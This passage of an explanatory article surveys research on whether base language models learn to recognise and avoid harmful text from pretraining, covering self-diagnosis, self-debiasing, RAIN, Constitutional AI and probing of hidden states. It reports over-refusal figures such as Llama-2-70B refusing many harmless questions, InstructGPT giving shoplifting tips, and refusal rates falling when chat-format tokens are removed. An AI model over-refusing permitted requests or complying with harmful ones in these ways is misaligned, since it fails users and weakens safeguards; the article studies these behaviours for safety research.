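# Can language models learn to filter harmful content from pretraining data alone?

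## Base models, tuned models and four meanings of filtering

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses by far the most text, mostly from the web, and produces a *base model*. Further training on instructions, on preferences between answers (from people or other AI systems), or on both turns it into a *tuned model*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Many tuned models decline to help with a burglary. How much of that the base model could already do before tuning is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "filtering" means.

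### What the pretraining loss contains

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a document with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the pretraining loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each term is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 at a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) write the same quantity with the sign flipped, as a likelihood to maximise, and point out that a model that learns to imitate internet text also learns to imitate its falsehoods and insults.

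The pretraining loss doesn't mark a text as good or bad. It is calculated the same way for a threat, a recipe and a court judgment condemning the threat, and the only way to lower the loss on the threat is to get better at predicting the text of threats.

Pretraining may still teach a model to recognize harm. Suppose a forum page holds an abusive comment followed by a moderator's warning. A model whose internal states separate abuse from banter can give the warning a higher probability, so learning the distinction helps it predict the text after the abuse. Learning to abstain from harmful text improves prediction only where the training text also avoids it, as in the chat transcripts that now circulate on the web. Base models should therefore be better at recognizing harmful text than at abstaining from it, though this argument doesn't show by how much.

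### Instruction tuning and human feedback

Instruction tuning continues next-token training on a much smaller, deliberately chosen set of instructions paired with good answers. The penalty now applies to the tokens of the answer, given the instruction. To make InstructGPT from OpenAI's base model GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors write demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted, for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. What the model learns about harm depends on the examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones substantially reduced harmful answers. Without such examples, instruction tuning may only make a model more compliant. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, found that the first instruction-tuned version of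 Mistral-7B complied with even their most unsafe test prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from comparisons. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked different answers to the same prompt, most of which the model itself had written. Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. The language model then wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Unlike a set of demonstrations, the rankings show which of the model's own outputs are worse than others. The preferences belong to particular people, in this case mostly about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and Ouyang and colleagues explicitly decline to call these preferences "human values".

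### One request, before and after tuning

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued the prompt as if it were part of a list of questions, adding others such as how to get away with murder and how to get an ex-girlfriend back. InstructGPT answered with a paragraph of shoplifting tips, which the researchers attributed to training data that prioritized helpfulness. They had picked the prompt by hand to show the problem, so the example is weak evidence of how often either model behaves this way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) told Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, a tuned model with more safety training, to explain how to break into someone's house. It replied that it could not fulfil the request.

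GPT-3's list of questions contains no advice on theft, and a judge might well rate it as safe. But GPT-3 responded in much the same way to an innocent request. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote more story prompts. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes this as normal for untuned models, which may repeat a question, invent new ones, add background, or give a rambling or unhelpful answer. Some newer base models do refuse harmful requests outright. Before calling a model's behavior filtering, one has to rule out that the model merely drifted away from the request, as GPT-3 did.

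### Two senses of filtering, and four abilities

Engineers often use "filtering" for something people do to a corpus before training. A classifier scores every document, and the developers drop those that fall below a cut-off. Korbak and colleagues write this as a change to the training objective. If $R$ scores how acceptable a passage is and $t$ is the threshold, the contribution of a document $x$ becomes

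$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_\theta(x) & \text{if } \operatorname{avg}(R(x)) > t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A document that scores below the threshold contributes nothing to training, so the language model learns nothing from it. The filtering depends entirely on the classifier and the people who chose its training labels, and does not require the language model to recognize harmful content.

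"Filtering" can also mean that the model itself distinguishes harmful text from harmless text and acts on the difference. Either kind of filtering can occur without the other. A model trained on a filtered corpus might never write a slur because it rarely saw one. If it were trained on unfiltered text instead, it might identify slurs very well and still write them freely. "Acts on the difference" is too vague to test because it covers several abilities that need different evidence.

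*Recognising* means telling harmful text from harmless text, whether the model shows this in its answers or researchers read it from the network's internal states. Vocabulary is enough in easy cases, but not when a historian quotes a slur from an old election poster to explain how the campaign worked, because the historian and the poster use the same word.

*Not producing* harmful text concerns what a model writes when nobody has made a request it could decline. If the prompt is half of a comment thread in which two people trade insults, the most likely next line is another insult, and the pretraining loss favours that prediction. To stay civil, the model would have to write a line that is less likely given its training data.

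*Refusing* is declining to carry out a request, and the difficulty is refusing only the harmful ones. "How do I kill a Python process?" looks dangerous but is about stopping a running program. Röttger and colleagues built a test from 250 harmless questions like this and 200 dangerous ones, which they wrote by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, they changed "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". They included the dangerous questions because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. The original version of Meta's Llama-2-70B chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%, which Röttger and colleagues attribute to oversensitivity to particular words.

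*Doing so reliably* means that the other three abilities still work after changes that don't affect the harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested tuned models on harmful instructions in the usual chat format, and again without the few formatting tokens that normally follow the user's words. Llama-3-Instruct-8B refused 96.0% of them in the usual format and 58.9% without those tokens. The instructions were identical in both cases, with no disguise or added argument.

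Zhao and colleagues also give a good reason to distinguish recognition from refusal. In three tuned models, they found that the internal states at the last token of each instruction clustered mainly by whether the instruction was harmful. The states for harmful instructions that a model accepted mostly clustered with those for harmful instructions it refused. A model can therefore represent an instruction as harmful and still comply. Because all three models were tuned, this is not direct evidence about base models, but it does mean that a model's failure to refuse is poor evidence that it failed to recognise harm.

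### What the scores count

Qi and colleagues test a model on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and have GPT-4 judge whether each answer is harmful. They call the share of harmful answers the *harmfulness rate* when nobody is trying to get around the model's safeguards, and the *attack success rate* when somebody is. Other researchers use *attack success rate* more loosely, for any test that may include such attempts.

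A low harmfulness rate can come from good judgement, blanket refusal or incompetence. *SafeTune* (2026) gave harmful prompts to four small models without any attack. Qwen3.5 0.8B wrote harmful responses to 74.5% of the prompts and Gemma3 1B to 54.0%. Llama3.2 1B and Deepseek-R1 1.5B wrote few, often because they returned a stock apology where a safe and useful reply was possible. With base models, incompetence is the bigger worry because a rambling non-answer counts as safe. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) ran the base model Olmo-3-7B on the unsafe XSTest prompts and had an automatic grader label refusal and harm separately. The grader labelled 62% of the non-refusals harmful, which leaves 38% that were neither refusals nor labelled harmful. The measured harmfulness rate can also be too high, because the harmful label covered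 answers that merely repeated the request.

A common way to count refusals is to search each answer for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) uses this method but notes that it catches memorised refusals and cannot tell whether the answer is coherent or contains harmful content. An apology followed by full instructions, for example, would count as a refusal. The paper therefore adds a second score, from a classifier that checks the content.

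Attack success rates depend on the attacker as much as on the model. If a model fails on 1% of independent tries and the attacker gets a hundred tries per request, at least one will succeed about 63% of the time; a study that allows a single try would report 1% for the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity. The criterion of harm also varies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats harmfulness as something that can't be observed directly and attack success as one way to measure it, and adds that people may judge the same content differently across languages and cultures. A large gap within one paper, with the same prompts and the same judge, is therefore much stronger evidence than a gap of a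 few points between two papers, which shows very little.

A *toxicity score* comes from a classifier that rates text for rudeness, hatred or abuse. Ouyang and colleagues used Perspective API. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, and defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Toxicity scores miss harmful text that is polite, such as InstructGPT's shoplifting tips. They are also unreliable on the historian's quotations, and the way researchers apply them can make this worse. Because Detoxify was trained mostly on short comments, Korbak and colleagues split their training documents into sentences and scored each one separately, which removes the context that shows a sentence is a quotation.

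### Why the evidence comes from open pairs

To find out what pretraining contributes, researchers need to compare the same network before and after tuning. In practice, this requires open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights. Lin and colleagues compare Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat, and Qi and colleagues compare that pair as well as Google's Gemma-7B and its tuned version. Published weights also let researchers inspect internal states, which a paid chat service does not expose. Tracing where a behaviour came from requires more than the weights, so Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B, whose training data, checkpoints and recipe are also public.

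Comparing a base model with its tuned version is an imperfect test, partly because developers seldom say what went into the tuning. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with roughly 70% of a harmful benchmark, but could not determine why because the company has not disclosed its alignment data or procedure. So if a base model and its tuned version refuse equally often, pretraining may have taught refusal, or the tuning may have contained hardly any examples of refusal. The base model also needs a prompt format. Wang and colleagues put the labels "User" and "Assistant" around each question so that Olmo-3-7B would answer it, and those labels already indicate what kind of document the model is continuing.

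## Recognising harmful text when asked

There is a reasonable argument that a base model should be able to label text as harmful or harmless when somebody asks it to:

1. The web contains many judgements about harmful text, such as complaints, moderators' notices and articles condemning a speech.
2. To predict those judgements well, a model has to tell the text they condemn from other text.
3. A question in the prompt can call up what the model has learned in this way.

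The web contains judgements about which text is harmful, though probably fewer usable ones than it seems. Moderators often delete the comment they object to and leave only the notice, so a model can't learn what provoked it. It also matters whose judgements they are. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, released in 2019, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, as Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023) explain in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*. Such a corpus over-represents the interests of a self-selected and mostly English-speaking group.

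Web pages also disagree about what is harmful. One page condemns a joke as racist, another defends it, and correctly predicting either reaction lowers the pretraining loss. Training therefore encourages the model to learn who tends to object to what, which is different from learning a single standard of harm. When asked without context whether something is harmful, the model will tend to give the kind of answer that followed similar questions in its training text.

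A model can sometimes predict a judgement without understanding much of the text. It can predict many moderators' notices from swear words alone, or from the name of the forum. A small network could learn only those cues. Only an experiment can show how far a model's recognition of harmful text goes beyond them.

The claim about questions is the least certain of the three. Even if a model's internal states separate threats from jokes, the prompt may not look like a document in which questions get correct answers, so the model may reply with more questions, as GPT-3 did to a prompt about shoplifting.

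### Self-diagnosis

The first clear test came from Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. They put a text in quotation marks and added a question about it. For the text "I'm going to hunt you down!", the next line of the prompt was "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and the last line was "Answer:". They didn't let the model write freely after that. They read off the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word and calculated

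$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_M(\text{Yes} \mid \text{sdg}(x,y))}{p_M(\text{Yes} \mid \text{sdg}(x,y)) + p_M(\text{No} \mid \text{sdg}(x,y))},$$

where $x$ is the text, $y$ is the attribute in question (here, a threat) and $\text{sdg}(x,y)$ is the whole prompt. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" a probability of 0.04, and spreads the other 0.84 over words that don't answer the question. The score is then 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. Because the formula ignores the 0.84, even a model that would usually ramble can get a meaningful score.

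The texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that includes tens of thousands of sentences generated by GPT-2. Schick and colleagues used Perspective API scores for six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. For each attribute, they built a test set of 20,000 sentences from the 10,000 with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. A sentence counted as having the attribute if Perspective gave it a probability above 50%. They used 2,000 labelled development examples to pick a cut-off for turning the language model's score into a yes or a no. The model can't learn from these labels because its weights stay fixed, but the cut-off compensates for any tendency to favour "Yes" regardless of the text.

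The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (adjustable weights), did no better than chance on any of the six attributes. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%. The largest version of Google's T5, with 11 billion, averaged 87.3%. T5 learned by filling in gaps in a text with the words on both sides visible, so its lead over GPT-2 may come from that training as well as its size. Schick and colleagues used a version of T5 with no other training, because Google had already fine-tuned the earlier public versions on other tasks.

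OpenAI trained the different sizes of GPT-2 on the same web pages, so the smallest model's training data contained the judgements too. That model was too small either to learn the distinction or to answer questions about it, and this test can't show which. GPT-2 was released well before transcripts of ChatGPT refusing requests spread across the web, so its 72.7% is cleaner evidence about ordinary web text than a higher score from a recent base model would be.

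### Wording and labels

Schick and colleagues then changed the prompt to test how much the result depended on it. Asking for "true" or "false" instead of "Yes" or "No" made little difference, and most rewordings of the question didn't matter much either. Removing the quotation marks around the text lowered accuracy slightly. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered it severely for almost every model, even though the question was still there. A base model can therefore score low because the prompt doesn't look enough like a question and answer.

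The description of toxicity in the prompt also affected the results. When the prompt used only the words "toxic language", the smaller models were no better than chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. Both T5 models' answers matched Perspective's more often when the prompt included Perspective's own description, "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", than when it gave none. So a definition in the prompt can bring a model's answers closer to the standard of the person asking, whereas without one the model can rely only on how its training text uses the term.

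All of these accuracies measure agreement with Perspective API, which isn't quite the same as recognising harm. GPT2-XL's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.64 with Perspective's (1 would be a perfect linear match), and an earlier study of a small sample of texts found a correlation of 0.65 between Perspective and human annotators. But GPT2-XL's test sets contained only the most and least toxic sentences. Leaving out the middle of a range tends to raise a correlation, and it also removes the borderline cases, which are the hard ones to judge. The similar correlations are therefore weak evidence that GPT2-XL was about as good as a person.

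Perspective also makes many mistakes. In a later experiment in the same paper, it detected the six attributes in an average of 43.8% of GPT2-XL's texts, while crowdworkers found them in 25.2% of the same texts. It assigned a 94.9% probability of sexual explicitness to a passage about putting a semen sample in a glass tube. *HateBench* (2025) reports that Perspective's accuracy on non-hateful text fell from 0.815 for text written by GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for text written by GPT-4.

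If Perspective relies too heavily on vocabulary, as Schick and colleagues warn it may, a language model that only spotted swear words would often agree with it. That probably accounts for some of the 72.7% and the 87.3%. Threats and identity attacks are a partial check because they don't need swear words. Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with GPT2-XL and got accuracies of 62% for threats and 61% for identity attacks, the two lowest in their study. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. These results suggest that the model recognises slightly more than profanity, although threats have telltale words too.

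Their overall average was 65.8%, also lower than the original 72.7%. Kumar and colleagues added two attributes, insults and political bias, but the average for the original six was about the same (65%). They attribute the drop to an update to the dataset, which by then included text from GPT-3. Whatever the reason, a seven-point drop in a replication with the same model and question suggests that the exact figures are not very reliable. GPT2-XL still beat chance on all eight attributes.

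### From recognition to avoidance

A model's ability to recognise toxic sentences it has written does not stop it from writing them. One could generate many sentences and discard those the model recognises as toxic, but that is slow, and it fails if every sentence is toxic. Schick and colleagues therefore designed *self-debiasing*, an algorithm that uses this recognition as the model chooses each word.

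At every step the algorithm runs the model twice. The first run gives the ordinary probability $p_M(w \mid x)$ of each possible next word $w$ after the text $x$. For the second run, the algorithm puts a sentence in front of the text that invites the unwanted behaviour, such as "The following text contains a threat:". The model then gives a new set of probabilities, $p_M(w \mid \text{sdb}(x,y))$, in which words that suit a threat are more likely than before. The algorithm takes the difference

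$$\Delta(w,x,y) = p_M(w \mid x) - p_M(w \mid \text{sdb}(x,y))$$

and lowers the probability of every word for which this is negative:

$$\tilde p_M(w \mid x) \propto \alpha(\Delta)\, p_M(w \mid x), \qquad \alpha(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0, \\ e^{\lambda \Delta} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the algorithm rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and a larger $\lambda$ means a harsher penalty.

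Suppose the text so far is "He ran into the street and called her a", and the unwanted attribute is rude language. In the ordinary run, "liar" has a probability of 0.20 and "taxi" has 0.10. In the run prompted for rudeness, "liar" rises to 0.30 and "taxi" falls to 0.04. The difference for "liar" is −0.10, so with $\lambda = 10$ the algorithm multiplies its probability by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If no other word is penalised, "liar" ends up at 0.084 and "taxi" at 0.114. With $\lambda = 100$ the factor would be almost zero, but Schick and colleagues set a minimum of 0.01, which leaves "liar" at about 0.0025. To suppress several attributes at once, the algorithm uses each word's lowest difference across them.

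Schick and colleagues give two reasons not to simply ask the model for harmless text. Language models at the time handled negation badly, and people write "The following text is not racist" mostly when somebody might think it was, so the phrase would steer a model towards race. Self-debiasing instead lowers the probability of words that a prompt for harmful text makes more likely. The other words keep their probabilities relative to one another.

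The main test used 1,225 prompts that push many models into highly toxic text. GPT2-XL continued each prompt for 20 tokens. The test compared self-debiasing with a list of banned words and with further training on documents that Perspective had scored as clean. The percentages are the shares of continuations in which Perspective found the attribute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, so lower is better.

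| Version of GPT2-XL | Toxicity | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda = 10$ | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda = 50$ | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda = 100$ | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| List of 403 banned words | 44.5% | 27.2% | – |
| Further training on 10,000 clean documents | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |

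At the harshest self-debiasing setting, the share of toxic continuations fell by about half, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Crowdworkers who rated continuations of 100 of the prompts found a similar drop, from 25.2% to 12.7% on average, and judged the debiased text slightly more fluent. Even the mildest self-debiasing, which changes no weights and uses no examples of good text, reduced toxicity more than further training on 10,000 clean documents did.

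Still, 29.5% is a lot of toxic text. The algorithm uses only the words before the one it is choosing, so it can't account for later words that would make a harsh word harmless. It also often penalises harmless words, and each attribute requires an extra run of the model.

The formula also works less well when the harmful continuation is very predictable. One prompt, taken from a police report, ended just as a man began to threaten a mother. GPT2-XL repeatedly wrote "I'm going to kill you", and with self-debiasing at $\lambda = 10$ it wrote exactly the same thing. A likely reason is that a word with a probability of 0.98 can gain at most 0.02 from the invitation. At $\lambda = 10$, a difference of that size reduces the word's weight by less than a fifth, so it easily remains the most likely word.

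A model can recognise an attribute well without being able to avoid it well. In the replication by Kumar and colleagues, GPT2-XL recognised insults best, at 72%, but self-debiasing reduced its insult score by only 27%, compared with an average of 50% for the six original attributes. Political bias fell by 21%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that removing a few trigger words eliminates most profanity, whereas text can still be insulting without curse words.

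Schick and colleagues also tried the algorithm on BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words. The test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped one half the time. RoBERTa preferred it 65.5% of the time before the algorithm was applied and 58.8% after, while the large BERT went from 59.7% to 56.4%. They hypothesise that RoBERTa improved more because its training data contained more biased web text, which helped it to recognise bias. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) lends this some support, since a small base model detected toxicity better the more toxic text it was pretrained on. T5 fits the hypothesis less well, because it was the best at self-diagnosis even though its developers had filtered its training pages with a list of banned words. However, it was also by far the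 largest model in the self-diagnosis test.

### A model that grades its own drafts

Self-debiasing acts on single words. *RAIN* (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference; Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) had base models evaluate longer stretches of their own drafts and go back when the evaluation was unfavourable.

From the text so far, the model proposes several possible next stretches. RAIN picks one and asks the model, as a multiple-choice question, whether the assistant's response is harmful. The answer "harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. RAIN asks twice with the options swapped and averages the two scores, so a model that always picks option A gets zero. It then goes back, updates the scores of the stretches that led to this draft and of similar ones, and searches again. At each choice it takes the stretch $X$ with the highest value of

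$$v(X) + c \, p(X) \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(X)}.$$

Here $v(X)$ is the stretch's average score so far, $p(X)$ is the model's probability for the stretch, $n(X)$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the total number of visits to all the alternatives, and $c$ is a constant Li and colleagues set to 2. Suppose the model gives a nasty reply a probability of 0.6 and a civil one 0.2. The nasty reply has an average score of −0.5 after three visits, and the civil reply has 0.5 after one. The formula gives 0.1 for the nasty reply and 0.9 for the civil one, so RAIN explores the civil reply next, even though the model was three times as likely to write the nasty one. When the search ends, RAIN keeps the stretch it visited most often.

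On a set of sensitive questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, this method raised the share of harmless answers from Meta's base model LLaMA 30B from 82.2% to 97.0%. Having the same model generate 500 answers and select the one it rated highest raised the share to only 88.1%. Ten human raters also found an improvement in another base model, LLaMA-2 13B, from 89.5% to 96.6%. The method increased computing time about fourfold.

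Larger models were again much better at judging their own answers. LLaMA 7B was accurate 52% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 60% at 13B, 81% at 30B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. How impressive 81% is depends on the mix of answers judged. Since 82% of LLaMA 30B's ordinary answers were harmless, labelling every answer harmless would be about as accurate on those. The rise in harmless answers from 82% to 97% with RAIN is better evidence, because a model that approved everything would give RAIN's search no basis for choosing between answers. LLaMA 7B's rate rose only slightly, from 64.4% to 69.3%, though Li and colleagues argue that even a small edge over guessing is useful. RAIN also made the smaller models slightly less helpful, so part of that gain may have come from answers that said less.

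Li and colleagues describe the capacity for alignment as entirely self-contained, which is a bit too strong. People wrote the question that specified what the model should look for, and a separate pretrained network measured how similar the stretches of text were. But the base model made the judgements, with no training on what counts as harmful.

### Base models and trained judges

*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), compares a base model's judgement with that of a network trained on human feedback, a comparison missing from both Schick's experiments and RAIN. The test was to pick the more helpful, honest and harmless of two replies in each of 438 conversations. Of these, 221 came from earlier work and had become too easy, as models were scoring well above 90% on them. The researchers wrote the other 217 to be harder. Most were subtle tests of harmlessness,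 and in some an evasive reply was the wrong choice.

Bai and colleagues compared pretrained models, which chose the better of two replies by answering a multiple-choice question, with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels. The preference models were the same kind of network as InstructGPT's reward model. The pretrained models improved with size, but the largest, at 52 billion parameters, did not quite match the preference models. Reasoning in writing before answering helped the larger models significantly. From these trends, Bai and colleagues expected models above 52 billion parameters to compete with the preference models. Choosing the better of two replies is easier than judging one reply alone, because it doesn't require knowing the limit of what is acceptable.

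In a second test, models were asked whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in 254 conversations, which two people had both rated as either extremely harmful or not harmful at all. Including worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy significantly, as did having the models write out their reasoning. Neither method changes the weights, so some of the apparent failure to recognise harm came from difficulty with the question.

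Bai and colleagues then used these judgements to train an assistant. A pretrained model compared pairs of replies to 182,831 provocative prompts, and its choices replaced human labels for harm. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harmlessness labels. This is probably the strongest practical evidence that pretraining teaches models to recognise harmful text, but people still contributed a lot. They wrote 16 principles for the comparisons, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give, and put examples of the labelling task in the prompt. People also supplied the labels for helpfulness. When the researchers wanted written reasoning along with the labels, they switched to a model already tuned to be helpful, because it reasoned better in writing.

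### The missing comparison

The obvious next experiment is to give a current base model and its tuned version the same harmful and harmless texts and compare how well they classify them. Such comparisons seem to be rare. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) comes close. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained on several hate-speech tasks, clearly beat the model it started from, which was only prompted. But that starting model may already have been tuned by its developer, since researchers often call any starting model a "base model". The researchers also acknowledge that their prompts were probably not the best possible. Finally, the experiment measures the benefit of training on hate speech in particular, which ordinary assistant tuning may not provide.

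Other recent work makes only part of this comparison. *xList-Hate* (2026) starts its training from untuned models so that earlier alignment can't explain the results, but this shows how well a base model learns from new labels rather than what it recognises without them. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) gives three models between 0 and 128 examples of harmful and harmless text, but all three are instruction-tuned. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but it measures the toxicity of what they write.

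The choice of prompt could bias the experiment. Tuned models have had much more practice at answering questions than base models, so a bare instruction would favour the tuned model even if both recognised harm equally well. Measuring the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", choosing a separate cut-off for each model and trying several prompt formats would reduce that advantage.

For now, the best recent evidence that tuning doesn't create the ability to recognise harmful text comes from studies of models' internal representations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate internal directions for five kinds of moral content in base models from seven families. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) concludes from four open-weight models that moral comprehension forms during pretraining, while most of the mechanism for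 refusal develops later.

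## Traces of harmfulness inside the network

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and then revises that list in stages called layers. These lists are the model's *hidden states*. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, and there are 32 layers. If $h_t^{l}$ is the list for token number $t$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}_t^{l} + \text{MLP}_t^{l}.$$

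The attention term brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and the MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) processes the information there. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the last layer. If pretraining teaches a model to separate threats from jokes, the difference should be somewhere in these numbers, even when its written answers ramble.

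### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for such a difference in BERT. They took verbs that earlier work had placed at either end or in the middle of a moral scale and put them into questions such as "Should I lie?". They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the vectors for these questions varied most, and called it the *moral direction*, $m$. A new phrase with vector $u$ gets the score $u \cdot m$, which measures how far $u$ extends along $m$. They rescaled the scores so that "killing people" got −1.

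These scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 people in a controlled study and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. They also depended on more than the verb, since "killing time" scored 0.4. Some scores were odd, such as −0.6 for "eating meat", which the online participants' answers put at 0.8 on the same scale. The direction identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of 966 pairs of similar statements, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person.

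It is less clear how much of this came from pretraining. Choosing the verbs already involved human judgement, and the correlation was moderate at best with randomly chosen verbs. The vectors also came from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained further to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors.

### How a probe works

Principal component analysis uses no labels. Most later studies do use labels, to train a *probe*, which is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. Researchers collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the language model without changing its weights, and record the hidden state at one layer, usually that of the last token. They then fit the probe to most of the prompts and test it on the rest. A common kind of probe calculates

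$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe had weights 1.5 and −1 and an offset of −0.5. Then $s$ would be 1.5, and the probe would give the prompt an 82% chance of being harmful. A simpler method uses the difference between the average harmful state and the average harmless one as $w$. Researchers obtain the refusal direction with the same subtraction.

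Training a probe on labeled prompts doesn't change the language model, so a probe can test what a base model learned without explicit correction. But high probe accuracy shows only that some difference between the harmful and harmless prompts is easy to read from the hidden states. That difference might be harmfulness, length, phrasing or vocabulary. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the difference.

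Probe studies report either accuracy, which depends on the probe's cut-off, or AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Base and chat models compared

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of base and tuned models. It covers five model families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon) with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in base and chat versions, except for Vicuna, which is a tuned Llama-2 with no base model of its own. The harmful prompts came from three public collections, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. At every layer, Zhou and colleagues trained two probes on the last token's state,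 a linear classifier and a neural network with 100 hidden units, and kept 30% of the prompts for testing.

Both probes did little better than guessing on the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. After one layer their accuracy approached 80%, and after a few more it passed 95%. The results were about the same for base models and chat models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining, not alignment.

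They take the poor result on the embeddings as evidence that the probes can't succeed by overfitting. But the last token's embedding only contains information about that token, which is often a punctuation mark. One layer later, attention has added information from the earlier words. Accuracy would therefore jump in much the same way whether the probes detected harmfulness or the presence of words like "bomb".

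Two further checks on tuned models are more informative. When Zhou and colleagues gave the harmless prompts random labels, the probes' accuracy stayed near 50% without chat formatting and below about 70% with it, so memorisation can't explain the earlier 95% accuracy. They also trained the probes to distinguish harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude. The topics were very similar, but average accuracy across layers was again around 95%. Claude's prompts were longer, averaging 13.9 tokens against 9.8, but the researchers couldn't confirm that length explained the high accuracy.

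This second check undermines the main result because the harmful and harmless prompts also came from different sources. A probe that can identify the source of a harmless prompt with 95% accuracy could score 95% on the main test without detecting harmfulness at all.

### What only the tuned models showed

Zhou and colleagues also examined what happens between the early layers and the answer. They used the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and converts it into next-token scores the way the model normally does at its final step. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the middle layers (roughly 16 to 24 of 32) produced tokens such as "sorry" and "cannot" for harmful prompts, and welcoming ones such as "glad" for harmless prompts. Later layers turned these into the opening words of a refusal or an answer. The base model Llama-2-7B produced similar formatting words, such as "answer", for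 both kinds of prompt. The other base models gave similar results, with meaningless tokens or words like "List" and "Item".

To measure how uniform a model's middle layers are, Zhou and colleagues took the $k$ highest-scoring tokens for each of $N$ prompts at layer $l$. If $f_l(t)$ is the number of prompts for which token $t$ made this list, and $T_l$ is the set of the $k$ most frequent tokens, the consistency of the layer is

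$$C_l = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{t \in T_l} \frac{f_l(t)}{N}.$$

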